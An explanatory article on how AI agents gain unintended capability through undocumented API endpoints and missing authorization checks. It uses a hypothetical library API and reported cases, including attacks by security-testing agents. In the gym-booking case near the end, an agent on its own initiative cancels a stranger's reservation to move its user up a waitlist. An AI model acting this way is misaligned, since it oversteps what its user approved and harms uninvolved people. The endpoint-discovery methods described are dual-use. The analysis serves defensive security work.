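# Undocumented API endpoints and unguarded privileged functions as sources of unintended AI agent capability

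## What an API offers, and to whom

An application programming interface (API) lets one program request actions from another. When a phone app shows a bank balance or a travel site books a seat, a program on the user's side sends a request over the network to a server, a computer that the service's owner runs. The server carries out the request or refuses it. An endpoint is an address where a server accepts requests. An operation is one thing the server does on request, such as cancelling a booking, and a single endpoint may offer several.

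For most of the web's history, programs sent the API requests their developers had written into them. An AI agent, which is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, browsing or running code, composes its own requests. What it can do depends on what the server will carry out, and servers often carry out more than their documentation lists or their owners meant to allow. Security engineers have long treated these extra functions as something attackers could exploit. An agent can also use them during an ordinary task, without anyone having planned an attack.

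### One request, there and back

In a hypothetical example, a public library lets members place holds (reservations) on books, and one member asks her agent to cancel her hold on a novel.

The model writes a tool call, and the software around the model turns it into a message in HTTP, the protocol that web browsers and servers share. Under *HTTP Semantics*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a request names a method and a target, and may also carry header fields and content. In the library's case, the method is DELETE, the target is the address of hold number 4471, and a header field holds a token, a string that proves the caller's identity or rights. HTTP is stateless, meaning each request must make sense without the ones before it, so the agent's software attaches the token every time.

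At the owner's end, a gateway may receive the message first and forward it to another machine. The server's software then compares the method and address with its routes, which are the combinations of method and address that developers have linked to code. If the address matches nothing, the server usually returns status code 404. If the address exists but does not support the method, the server should return 405 or 501, though it may return 403 instead to reveal less, as *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* (2026) points out.

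Once a request matches a route, the server should make two checks that people often confuse. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization decides whether that caller may perform this operation on this record. The status codes add to the confusion because 401 is named "Unauthorized" but concerns authentication. It means that the request "lacks valid authentication credentials", in the standard's wording as reproduced in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2023). A server that recognises the caller but refuses the request normally returns a 403.

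*Mind the Boundary* (2026), which describes connecting AI agents across separate Google Cloud projects and accounts, reports both refusals in one system. A request with a token issued for the wrong service got a 401, and a request without permission to invoke the service got a 403. One agent in the system answered questions from documents. Its searches succeeded, but it got a 403 when it tried to open the files, so its answers were incomplete until the developers gave its account permission to read them.

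HTTP defines status codes for refusing a request, but developers must write the checks that decide when to refuse. They need a function-level check of whether the caller's role may use the operation at all, and an object-level check of whether the caller may act on the particular record. If they leave out either check, requests it would have refused go through.

The server then deletes the hold and replies, typically with a code in the 200s. Even such a code does not prove that a request had its intended effect. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to use a feature of the business platform ServiceNow that lets an administrator act as another user. The agent found what looked like the right endpoint and received a 200, but the switch never took effect because it depended on browser cookies that the agent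 did not have.

### What documentation does and does not do

API documentation describes operations for the people and programs that will call them. Much of it is written as machine-readable files in the OpenAPI format. The OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.2.0* defines the format as a way for humans and computers to understand a service without seeing its source code or watching its network traffic. A file lists addresses, the methods each address accepts, the parameters (values the caller fills in), and the kinds of credentials the service uses.

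It can also state scopes, which are labels on a token that limit it to a particular group of operations. The OpenAPI Initiative's *Describing API Security* gives the example of a noughts-and-crosses service with one scope for reading the board and another for writing to it.

An API's description does not bind the server, which runs its own code when a request arrives and usually never reads the description. Oaskit's *Authorizing Requests*, the manual page of a library for building web servers, calls the security part of the description "purely informational" and leaves authentication to the developer. Some servers do use the description. The OpenAPI Initiative lists server-side routing among its uses, and Debian's *Mojolicious::Plugin::OpenAPI::Security* documents a plugin, marked experimental, that applies the description's security section on the server. A server built this way has fewer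 chances to drift from its description, though code still enforces the rule.

The files also leave out a lot. The specification allows the list of security mechanisms to be incomplete, "up to being empty or absent". *SilentProbe* (2026) audited 2,501 public API documents containing 721,320 parameters and found that only 15.2% of the parameters carry any constraint that a machine can check. In 40.1% of the documents, at least one constraint appears only in prose. These figures cover constraints on the form of a value, such as a date format or a list of permitted words. OpenAPI has standard fields for credentials, scopes and role names, but none for a rule about whose record a value may point to, such as "only the caller's own holds".

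### How an agent differs from an ordinary client

The library's phone app is an ordinary client. Its developers gave it a button for each thing a member may do, and each button sends one kind of request. If the server would also accept other requests, the member is unlikely to find out, so in practice she is limited to what the app offers.

HTTP has never guaranteed such a limit. The IETF standard calls a program that sends requests a "user agent", whether or not a person is operating it, and notes that many user agents cannot adequately warn their users about security or privacy concerns. Automated clients are not new, but much less of their behaviour is now fixed in advance. Earlier software agents relied on predefined rules, as Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM agents security duality*, while agents built on language models adapt to settings for which nobody prepared them.

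Bechard and colleagues gave agents 729 tasks on three business platforms and compared several ways of acting. One group of agents chose from ready-made tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. Another had a terminal and could send the platform any request. In one run, a terminal agent had to order a tablet from a company catalogue. It used wrong addresses, read the 404 replies and tried others. It then repaired a badly formed request and placed the order, but a user who read only the final message would see none of these requests.

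Documentation made little difference overall. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the terminal agents completed 72.7% of tasks without documentation and 71.8% with it; with Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 78.7% and 79.2%. This may be partly because the models' training data covered these well-known platforms. On ERPNext, the least common of the three, documentation raised Sonnet's success rate by 4.7 percentage points.

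The catalogue of tools limited agents far more, to 32.9% with Sonnet, and a single generic tool for sending any request raised the figure to 73.5%. However, a narrow catalogue did not reliably restrict what agents could reach. In 12 ServiceNow tasks, Bechard and colleagues found that the agent with the catalogue created a script and ran it on the server to reach data that no tool exposed.

Peng (2026), in *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage*, gave an agent 58 tasks that the APIs of ten self-hosted applications supported. The agent completed 56 with a full API reference and 50 with one that listed only methods and addresses. Most of the six additional failures involved requests with field names the agent could not guess.

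Two incidental observations are more relevant here. When agents got stuck, they fetched the application's OpenAPI file from the server on their own initiative to look for endpoints. And in a wiki where only the graphical interface could restore an earlier version of a page, an agent got the same result by writing the old text back through the ordinary edit operation. Peng concludes that what an agent can reach depends on what is callable and discoverable, and is not limited by what the vendor intended. The agents held administrator credentials, so the result describes a structural risk but does not measure how common such vulnerabilities are.

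Bechard and colleagues conclude that the place to control an agent is its credential. Forbidding particular commands achieves little when one permitted command can send any request. The agent is then limited only by what the server will do for whoever holds that credential.

### Four sets for one caller

It helps to ask four questions about a single caller with a single token. Each answer is a set of operations, each paired with the records it touches, because cancelling one's own hold and cancelling a stranger's are different powers even though the same operation does both.

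The documented set contains what the documentation given to that caller lists. The permitted set is everything the server will in fact carry out for the caller. The intended set is everything the owner means the caller to be able to do. The needed set is whatever the task at hand requires. Unintended capability is what lies in the permitted set but not in the intended set:

unintended = permitted − intended

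The four sets differ in how easy they are to determine. Anyone can read the documented set. Finding the permitted set requires reading the server's code or trying requests. The intended set is the hardest to determine because it depends on policies, contracts and what people have in mind, and for some operations nobody has ever decided whether the caller should have them. Such an operation counts as unintended under the definition, because the owner does not positively intend the caller to have it. The owner may well decide later to allow it, which adds it to the intended set. The capability is then no longer unintended, even though the server has not changed.

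Gaps between the other sets are different problems. Documentation can list operations that no server will perform. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) audited about 204 documented endpoints of Agentverse, a platform for hosting agents, and found that most of those for managing individual agents in its newer hosting version returned 404 errors. A caller may also hold rights that the owner intends it to have but that its task does not need. The principle of least privilege, that a program should hold only the rights its task needs, addresses that excess. If the member asks her agent to renew a loan and it also pays a fine, the agent has overstepped its task but has not used an unintended capability, because members are supposed to be able to pay their fines.

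### The library's ten operations

The invented library's API has ten operations, three of which are missing from the documentation that members and their programs receive. The last column shows what happens when a request arrives with an ordinary member's token.

| Operation | Documented | Whom the library means it for | Result with a member's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| searchCatalogue | yes | everyone | works |
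| viewLoan | yes | members, own loans | works on own loans only |
| placeHold | yes | members, for themselves | works for herself only |
| cancelHold | yes | members, own holds | works on any member's hold |
| renewLoan | yes | members, own loans | works on own loans only |
| updateContact | yes | members, own details | works on own details only |
| payFine | yes | members, own fines | works on own fines only |
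| waiveFine | no | staff | works |
| reorderHolds | no | staff | refused |
| exportMembers | no | administrators | works, on an old host |

To cancel the hold on the novel, the needed set contains only cancelHold on hold 4471. The intended set contains the seven documented operations, each limited to the member's own account. The permitted set also includes three powers that the member and her agent were not meant to have: cancelling other people's holds, waiving fines, and exporting the membership list.

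One of the three involves a documented operation. An agent can read the documentation correctly, discover nothing hidden, and still transpose two digits when it asks the server to cancel hold 4417. It will then remove a stranger's reservation and receive the same 200 response.

"Undocumented" and "unintended" are different properties, and they occur in all four combinations. For example, a member renewing her own loan is documented and intended, cancelling a stranger's hold is documented but unintended, and waiving a fine with a member's token is both undocumented and unintended.

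The library member has no operation that is both undocumented and intended for them, so this example uses a librarian. The library built reorderHolds so that librarians could move a reader up the queue, but the documentation that callers receive omits it. Real systems have many such operations. *APISENSOR* (2026) monitored the traffic of Dify, a platform for building language-model applications, and found endpoints that Dify's management console used constantly but its API reference omitted, including one for managing an application's API keys.

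Changing an API's documentation does not fix a missing permission check. If the library published a page about waiveFine, the operation would be documented, but every member could still waive fines. If it deleted the page about cancelHold, anyone who remembered the address could still cancel other people's holds.

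## Undocumented endpoints and how agents find them

An undocumented endpoint answers requests but is missing from the documentation its callers receive. Whether an endpoint counts as undocumented therefore depends on the caller. The library's staff may have a manual that explains reorderHolds, but members and their agents never see it. Owners leave endpoints out for several reasons, deliberate or not, and the reason affects how an agent is likely to find them.

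### Where they come from

Most undocumented endpoints probably exist because a website's own pages need them. When a member opens the library's site, a script in the page requests her loans, her fines and a list of new books from the server. The library wrote the endpoints for these requests for its own site and had no reason to describe them to anyone else. Most sites where people log in and do things probably have such endpoints. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) claims that every modern website has them, which is a little too strong, since a site made of fixed pages needs none.

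Other endpoints are left over from old versions of an API. When an owner releases a new version, existing apps still depend on the old one, so both run for a while. If nobody sets a date to shut the old version down, it keeps running after the documentation stops covering it. In the library, exportMembers still works on an old host (a named machine on the network) for this reason.

Developers also run test and pre-production hosts, which are copies of the system for trying out changes before release. Owners may guard these copies less carefully because outsiders are not supposed to use them, and this becomes serious if a copy holds real data. The 2026 case of Australia's Medicare statistics portal involved a pre-production server.

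Debug routes help developers working on their laptops by showing what is happening inside a program, such as the values it held when it failed, but they are dangerous on a public server.

Some owners run one API for several audiences and show each audience only part of it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) notes that a private API may be open only to subscribed partners or to other departments of the same company. The documentation partners receive then covers operations that the public version leaves out.

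The usual names for these endpoints are confusing. Tham and colleagues use "shadow API" for the ordinary internal operations behind a web page. According to Security Boulevard's *NIST's Guidelines for API Protection* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses it more narrowly, for interfaces that developers built for debugging or as a quick fix and that bypassed security review. NIST also defines "zombie" APIs, which the owner should have shut down, and "orphaned" APIs, which have no clear owner. These labels describe management failures, and more than one can apply to the same endpoint. For example, an old version whose team has disbanded is both a zombie and an orphan. Neither label applies to the operation that fetches a member's loans for the library's home page.

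### OWASP's category for lost endpoints

OWASP's 2023 list of ten major API security risks includes *Improper Inventory Management* (API9:2023). Under this entry, an API has a "documentation blindspot" if its owner cannot say which environment a host belongs to, who should have network access to it, or which version it runs. Missing or outdated documentation also counts, as does having no plan for retiring each version. The entry also covers data passed to outside companies, a separate problem from hidden endpoints.

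A forgotten host can lack a protection that the official one has. In one of OWASP's examples, a social network limited how often a caller could guess the six-digit code for resetting a password. A separate component between callers and the official address enforced the limit, rather than the API's own code. A researcher found a beta host that ran the same API without that component. Because there are only a million six-digit codes, the researcher could try them until one worked and reset any user's password.

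The password reset in this example was an ordinary public operation, and only its second address was undocumented. A complete and accurate list of operations would not have revealed the problem, so an API inventory also has to include hosts and versions.

A Japanese translation of the full entry, *API9:2023 不適切なインベントリ管理 (Improper Inventory Management)*, also includes OWASP's ratings of the weakness as widespread and easy to exploit, with a moderate technical impact. The impact can sometimes be much worse, because an old API version may use the same database as the current one, and attackers can sometimes reach administrative functions through outdated endpoints in the old version. OWASP also warns that ordinary web searches and specialised search engines for internet-connected machines are often enough to find a target.

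An endpoint can be undocumented for callers without being a failure of inventory under API9, which concerns what the owner knows. The library keeps reorderHolds on its own list, so leaving it out of the members' documentation is not an inventory failure. Forgetting that the old host still runs exportMembers is an inventory failure.

### What gives an endpoint away

A browser needs an address to send a request, so a website has to deliver the addresses of its internal operations to every visitor's machine, usually inside a script. Developers often compress these scripts by removing spaces and shortening names, which makes them tedious for people to read, but the addresses still have to work. OWASP's testing guide tells testers to look through the code a site sends to browsers, with the goal of finding every endpoint, "documented or undocumented".

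CovertSwarm's *When the API Lies* describes an agent finding an undocumented endpoint during an authorised test. CovertSwarm, a security firm, was testing a retail customer's staff management and scheduling system, and its agent had to find out whether a standard user could become an administrator. The agent's plan included an address for updating a user, but requests to it failed with an error whose wording suggested that the server chose which code to run from the names in the address. The agent then downloaded the site's main script, 5.2 megabytes of compressed code, and searched it for the update operation. The correct address used "members" instead of "member", and the field that set a user's rights also had a different name from the one the agent expected.

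Once it had the right names, the agent used a standard account to give another user administrator rights, which worked because the server did not check the caller's role. It then reversed the change. This report comes from a firm that sells this kind of testing, and outsiders cannot check it because the firm does not name the customer. Still, each step is plausible on its own, and an agent trying to fix a failed request during an ordinary task could take the same steps as far as finding the correct address.

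Some APIs provide a description of their operations on request. GraphQL, a query language for APIs, has a standard query that returns the schema, which lists the available data types and operations. Owners can disable this query for outsiders, but some leave it on because it is convenient for developers. An OpenAPI file on the server provides similar information, and Peng's agents fetched one when they got stuck.

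Google's equivalent is the discovery document, a machine-readable list of an API's endpoints and parameters. Google publishes these for its public APIs, but they also exist for internal ones. *Hacking Google with A.I. for $500,000*, by a security researcher who publishes as brutecat, describes a long effort to collect them under Google's vulnerability reward programme. Google had attached visibility labels to some operations, so that they appeared in the document only when the request named the right label. In one example, the document was about 253 kilobytes without a label and 329 kilobytes with an internal one, an increase of 30%.

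Supplying a label in the request for a discovery document returned a larger document, but did not by itself let anyone call more methods. According to brutecat's map of how Google handles a request, the server separately checks whether the caller's project has the label, and if it does not, responds that the method does not exist. Google had also removed the usual address for discovery documents from most of its APIs in July 2025. This slowed brutecat down, but brutecat still collected documents for more than 1,500 APIs.

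People and conventional programs found these documents. The researcher brutecat and a friend collected keys from about 61,200 versions of Google's Android apps, visited more than 2,800 Google domains, and wrote a program to test which keys worked where. The AI then tested the operations. It stopped after a few attempts on each API until brutecat added a rule that it could finish only after calling every endpoint at least once. The case is good evidence that hidden descriptions leak, but it reveals little about whether an agent would have found them alone.

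Error pages can reveal even more than a description meant for developers. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx of the consultancy Security Research Labs (SRLabs) describe examining a large company's public AI assistant without using an agent themselves. A script in the assistant's web page contained the address of the server behind it, which is common and often harmless. That server ran Django, a framework for building websites, with debug mode switched on. They sent it a single malformed request without logging in, and it returned an error page that listed every route on the server, including undocumented internal ones.

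The same page showed the administrator's user name and password. With these, the three could read all the conversations on the platform, where they also found users' working tokens. One token could look up any profile in a company directory with millions of accounts. All of this access followed from one debug setting, and the page would have been far less damaging if it had listed only the routes. SRLabs reported the problem and the company fixed it. The account does not name the company or mention permission beforehand.

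Names are a weaker but common clue. Developers follow conventions, so an address containing "v2" suggests that there was once a "v1", and test hosts often have "beta" or "staging" in their names. A language model has seen many such names in training and can guess others. The server's refusals then help to sort good guesses from bad ones, since a reply that forbids a request may confirm that the address exists. Even when a server reports a hidden operation as missing, the reply can reveal that the operation exists. On brutecat's map, Google's reply for a hidden method had a different format from its reply for one that did not exist.

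### Why agents meet them during ordinary work

Security testers look for these clues on purpose, but an agent may run into them during a task like booking a table, because reading a page's code is one of the ways it uses the page. According to *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), web agents usually read a page through its Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's structured representation of the page, and often through its visual appearance as well. They then plan clicks and typing, and revise the plan as the page responds.

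The DOM can contain things a person does not see, such as hidden buttons, the addresses that forms submit to, and links to the page's scripts. Suppose the library's "Cancel hold" button does nothing when the agent clicks it. If the agent can also run code, it may read the script, work out what request the button should have sent, and send it directly. If it gets the request right, it has used an undocumented route to do something its user is entitled to do. But if the library uses the same script for members and staff, the agent may also come across the address of waiveFine without looking for it.

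An agent that sees only screenshots and can only click is limited to roughly what a person could do on the page. Giving the agent access to page code, network traffic or a terminal removes that limit, and developers have good reasons to do so.

Speed is one reason for agents to call endpoints directly instead of browsing pages. Tham and colleagues say that agents repeatedly browse pages to work out the same callable routes, each starting from nothing. Their system records routes from real browsing traffic and stores them for agents to call directly. On information-retrieval tasks across 94 domains, calls to stored routes took 950 milliseconds on average, compared with 3,404 for an automated browser. The result needs some caution, because the comparison assumes that the system has already learned the routes and because Tham works at a company called Unbrowse AI. Still, calling a route directly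 is likely to be faster than going through the page, even when the site's owner doesn't want programs to do it.

The proposal also includes sharing the routes. If one agent's discovery goes into a common store, later agents can call the endpoint without having read the page. Many agents could then routinely use an operation on the site that one agent found by accident.

In the experiments by Bechard and colleagues and by Peng, agents also searched for endpoints, although their tasks were ordinary office work and nobody had asked them to find security holes. Neither experiment measured how often such a search finds an operation the owner would object to.

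### CodeWall's accounts of Jack & Jill and Lilli

In two widely reported cases from early 2026, the agents had instructions to break in. Both accounts come from CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, and each ends with an invitation to potential customers.

CodeWall's *AI vs AI* is about Jack & Jill, a London recruitment platform with separate logins for job candidates and companies. One of the platform's tools fetched job advertisements from any web address a user supplied. CodeWall says that the tool would also fetch pages from the platform's internal services, and that its agent used this to obtain the complete API documentation, which covered 220 endpoints, without logging in.

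One of the 220 endpoints assigned each user to a company based on the user's email domain. The agent combined this with a test login that the platform had left enabled and a missing role check to gain administrator rights over a company's account. The company was CodeWall itself, which already had an account on the platform, so the claim that any other client was equally exposed is an inference, though a reasonable one.

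CodeWall says the agent put the attack together within an hour. According to its timeline, the assessment started on 28 February and the full chain was confirmed on 5 March, so the hour may cover only part of the work. CodeWall told Jack & Jill's chief executive about the attack on 5 March and says a fix followed within an hour. Its account does not mention getting permission beforehand. The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter* points out that all the details come from CodeWall and that nobody has published an independent verification.

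The other case has better support because the owner confirmed part of it. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes an attack on Lilli, the consulting firm's internal AI assistant. According to CodeWall, its agent found public API documentation listing more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no authentication. One of the 22 saved users' searches to a database. That endpoint handled the search terms safely but copied field names directly into a database command, which let callers add their own commands (SQL injection).

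CodeWall says the agent could read and change the entire production database within two hours, including 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms a vulnerability and says McKinsey fixed it within hours. It adds that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

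Edward Kiledjian, a security analyst who had no access to McKinsey's systems, considers the attack plausible but its scale unproven in his commentary *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026). He objects that CodeWall did not distinguish between the data an attacker could have reached, the data the agent accessed, and the data it took away. If CodeWall's large numbers describe the data within reach and McKinsey's denial concerns the data accessed, both could be true. He also notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or technical proof, and he doubts the two-hour figure because this kind of attack usually extracts data slowly. CodeWall had cited McKinsey's public policy on reporting vulnerabilities, but Kiledjian found no confirmation that the policy covered Lilli's production systems.

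The dispute over how much data was exposed does not affect how the agent got in. According to CodeWall, in both cases the agent obtained documentation that the owner had written for its own developers, so it did not have to guess hundreds of addresses. Lilli's documentation was public, so its endpoints were not undocumented in practice, though McKinsey may have regarded them as internal.

### Does hiding an endpoint protect it?

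Hiding an endpoint can still offer some protection, since nobody can call it without knowing that it exists. Most people who use the library's website will never read its scripts, and most attackers have easier targets than an undocumented endpoint.

The argument depends on searching being expensive. A person looks for a hidden endpoint only if the likely reward is worth the effort, or roughly if

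chance of success × value of what is found > cost of searching

An owner who protects an endpoint only by hiding it assumes that finding it will be too much work for anyone interested. CovertSwarm says its customer's flaw was protected only by an assumption that "nobody would bother to look".

Agents lower that cost. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack on Lilli took two hours and $20 in tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. The $20 is Price's own figure and presumably excludes the cost of building the agent, and Kiledjian's doubts about the two hours apply to it too. But even a hundred times that amount would be $2,000, which is little compared with the value of a consulting firm's internal conversations.

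An agent doing ordinary work may learn the address of an undocumented operation with no extra effort, because it has already read the script to complete its task. If agents share routes, as Tham and colleagues propose, one search can also serve everyone who uses the store. An owner who considers only who would bother to look for the operation overlooks these callers, who can find it without looking.

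The SRLabs case suggests that the argument was already weak before agents. Three people with a browser and no special tools got from a page script to a company directory, and they say each step required essentially no skill. Agents make such searches easier and more common, but the information was often already available to anyone who looked. However, brutecat's work on Google took months of accumulated knowledge and a great deal of software, so a determined owner can still make searching slow and difficult.

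Hiding endpoints can therefore still help, for example by reducing accidents, provided the owner does not rely on it to block access. If the library removes staff functions from the script that members' browsers receive, an agent cancelling a hold is much less likely to learn about waiveFine. OWASP similarly recommends showing API documentation only to people authorised to use the API. When McKinsey took the more important step of closing Lilli's unauthenticated endpoints, it also blocked public access to the documentation, according to CodeWall.

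Removing references to a faulty operation may also delay its discovery while developers repair it. Hiding can make discovery easier to detect too, because any request to an address that no page or current app uses is unusual and worth investigating. Monitoring for such requests does not help with the internal operations behind a busy website, where an agent's request can look just like one from the site's own script.

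An address can also be too long and random to guess. Someone making a thousand guesses a second could try every six-digit code in under 17 minutes, but could not feasibly try every 128-bit string. An address containing a random string of that length works like a password and has to be kept secret. Anyone who finds it in a page script, a log file or a shared store of routes can use it, because the server has no other way to tell callers apart.

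Hiding an operation also has a drawback that owners may overlook. Fewer outsiders test it, and its developers may take less care because they expect only friendly callers. As a rule of thumb, brutecat suggests that a Google API that accepts calls only from the company's internal sites was probably never meant to be public and "probably has bugs". The researcher earned $9,000 for an access control flaw in one such API, which managed content for Google's support site.

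## Operations that do not check who may use them

Whether an agent can use an operation it has found depends on what the server checks when the request arrives. Three gaps are common. Developers may enforce a rule only in the website, omit the object-level check of whose record the request names, or omit the function-level check of the caller's role.

### Three failures, one request each

An interface-only rule is a limit that a website or app applies to its users but that its server does not enforce on incoming requests. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists this weakness as CWE-602, *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security*, and defines it as a server relying on the client to carry out a mechanism meant to protect the server.

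Suppose the library from the earlier example introduces a limit of two renewals per loan. Its developers hide the "Renew" button after the second renewal but change nothing on the server. If a member's agent sends a third renewal request directly, the server extends the loan.

A missing object-level check is first on OWASP's 2023 list, as API1:2023, Broken Object Level Authorization. It is also called by an older name, insecure direct object reference. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* describes an attack in which a caller replaces the identifier of their own record with someone else's. The library's cancelHold is vulnerable to this attack.

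OWASP lists a missing function-level check as API5:2023, Broken Function Level Authorization. According to the summary in *API 05:2023 — Broken function level authorization*, such an API relies on the client to call only the ordinary or administrative operations appropriate for its user, as the library's API does with waiveFine.

| Failure | Request with a member's token | Is the record hers? | May members use the operation? | Why the library would refuse |
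|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface-only rule | renewLoan on her own loan, for the third time | yes | yes | the loan has reached its limit |
| Missing object-level check | cancelHold on hold 4417 | no | yes | the hold belongs to someone else |
| Missing function-level check | waiveFine on her own fine | yes | no | only staff may waive fines |

Each request needs a different test. Checking ownership and role would not stop the third renewal, because the loan is the member's own and members may renew loans. The server has to count renewals to refuse it. A role check alone would not protect the stranger's hold, since the stranger and the caller are both members. MITRE's *CWE-862* warns that enforcing roles may not stop a user from attacking others with the same role.

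The categories can overlap because "interface-only" describes where the developers put a rule, while the other two names describe which check the server lacks. If the library stops members from waiving fines only by hiding the "Waive fine" button, waiveFine has an interface-only rule and also lacks a function-level check.

CWE-862, "Missing Authorization", applies whenever a product makes no authorization check before someone reaches a resource or performs an action. It is often associated with administrative functions, but it covers object-level failures as well as function-level ones. In one of MITRE's object-level examples, a bulletin board asks for a user name and password and then displays whichever private message the user requests, even if it was for someone else.

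### The missing line in a cancel operation

The library's developers wrote cancelHold roughly like this:

```
cancelHold(request):
    caller = memberFromToken(request.token)
    if caller is unknown: return 401
    hold = findHold(request.holdId)
    if hold does not exist: return 404
    delete hold
    return 200
```

The code establishes who is calling and then makes no further use of the answer. A version with the ownership check has one more line:

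```
cancelHold(request):
    caller = memberFromToken(request.token)
    if caller is unknown: return 401
    hold = findHold(request.holdId)
    if hold does not exist: return 404
    if hold.memberId != caller.memberId: return 403
    delete hold
    return 200
```

The server has to take the caller's member number from the token. If it read the number from a field in the request instead, an agent could enter the stranger's number and pass the check.

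The two versions behave differently only when a request names somebody else's hold. The library's own app never sends such a request, because it shows a member only her own holds, so a developer who tests cancellation by pressing the button sees nothing wrong.

According to a Japanese translation of OWASP's *API1:2023 オブジェクトレベル認可の不備 (Broken Object Level Authorization)*, this failure is common because servers usually do not keep full track of what a client is doing, so they rely on the identifiers in each request to decide which record to use. OWASP rates the failure as widespread and easy to exploit, and advises developers to check permissions in every endpoint that takes a record's identifier and acts on that record.

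Long random identifiers, like long random addresses, help only until something reveals them, such as an operation that lists everyone waiting for a class. OWASP also notes that the server's reply usually shows whether a request succeeded. An agent can use that reply to choose its next step.

MITRE describes two ways developers come to omit authorization checks. They may adapt a single-user program for many users without adding the checks it now needs. They may also assume that callers cannot change parts of a request such as headers or cookies. An agent that writes its own requests can change either.

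The function-level check for waiveFine is just as short:

```
    if caller.role != "staff": return 403
```

The same line would be wrong in cancelHold because it would stop members from cancelling their own holds. Developers have to decide which check each operation needs, so correct code in one operation is only weak evidence that the code in a neighboring operation is correct too.

### How a documented endpoint can have each failure

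All three failures can occur even when the address is documented. The library's documentation for renewLoan could accurately state its policy of allowing two renewals. Developers who write apps for the library would follow that limit, but the server would still accept a third renewal.

The documentation for cancelHold does not show the problem, because a request to cancel a stranger's hold differs from a request to cancel one's own only in the hold number.

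Both documented and undocumented operations can fail to check the caller's role. The failure is easier to associate with hidden endpoints, because owners often leave staff operations out of public documentation, but some owners publish one reference for everybody and mark certain operations "administrators only". Honest callers can see from the label what the owner wants, but the server still has to check the role.

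A documented address can also accept a method that its documentation omits. The notes page *Broken Function Level Authorization* reproduces OWASP's questions for testers, one of which is whether a user can perform a sensitive action by changing the method from GET to DELETE. An agent that knows how to read a record at an address could easily try deleting it there. The page also warns against judging from an address whether an operation is administrative. In one of its examples, an operation that exports all users has an address under "users" that does not indicate it is for administrators.

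### The gym booking agent

Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian company that sells AI products to businesses, wanted places in gym classes that filled up quickly. He gave the job to OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model use tools and websites on a person's behalf. His copy ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Bird described what happened in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates it to 30 April 2026. The story became widely known when ABC News, the Australian public broadcaster, reported it on 10 August.

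Bird first asked the agent to book a popular morning class. Minutes later, the agent reported that it could book classes far earlier than the gym allowed. How much earlier is unclear, because Bird writes "months" while NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System, Books Slot And Removes User* mentions both "several weeks" and months.

The accounts also differ on whether the agent made such a booking. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that it did, while Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that it offered Bird the option. Bird writes only that the agent could make such a booking.

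Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent cancelled the reservation of the person in first place. It told Bird that the API had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI Genie in the Wild*). It described the cancellation as a test and told him that he had moved from fourth to third.

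IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that the agent took first place for him. That conflicts with the agent's message, and removing one person ahead of him would have moved him up only one place.

Bird told the agent to put the person back on the list. The agent replied that it could not, that the person would have to rejoin themselves, and that it should have been more careful.

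The likely reason is that another operation had a working check. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that the agent attributed the failure to the authorization on various API calls. Bird also writes that some of the API's mutations (GraphQL operations that change data) enforced authorization correctly. So the server probably let any member cancel a stranger's place but let only the stranger rejoin the list, which would explain why the agent could not undo the cancellation.

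Bird then had the agent write to the gym's software supplier. The email explained the flaw, suggested fixes and compared the faulty mutations with the ones that worked. He points out that the agent wrote it only because he told it to.

Bird had asked the agent for a place in a class and had asked about moving up a list. The agent decided on its own to look for a way around the booking window, to try a cancellation, and to try it on a real person. The Indian Express (2026) stresses that Bird never told it to remove anyone or exploit the flaw.

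Bird's question about the waiting list was still somewhat ambiguous. Moving up a list usually requires someone ahead to leave it, and a commenter on Schneier's post asked why Bird was alarmed to get what he had requested. But asking whether something is possible is different from asking for it to happen. The agent could have answered that he could properly move up only if someone cancelled. It could also have told him what it suspected without testing it on a stranger.

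The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which is responsible for the government's cyber security advice, draws the same distinction. Its notice describes the removal as a way of completing the user's task that he "didn't explicitly approve".

IBTimes UK reports that the website showed members booking limits that the underlying system did not enforce. Bird would have been booking for himself, using an operation open to every member, so neither an ownership check nor a role check would have refused the request. The server needed to compare the class date with the last date open for booking.

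The cancellation was possible because an object-level check was missing, as in the library's cancelHold. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) also identifies the flaw as OWASP's API1. Neither step depended on a missing function-level check, because members are meant to be able to make and cancel bookings.

The agent presumably needed the reservation's identifier to cancel it, and Bird does not explain how the agent got that identifier. The commenter who questioned Bird's alarm also suggested, plausibly, that the gym must have exposed its whole waiting list. If so, the system gave members information they did not need, and the missing ownership check let them act on it.

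Any member who knew how to send requests to the server could also have cancelled the reservation. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the agent did not create the vulnerability and simply found it faster than a human would. The first claim is clearly right, but the second is harder to judge because nobody knows whether a member had already noticed the flaw.

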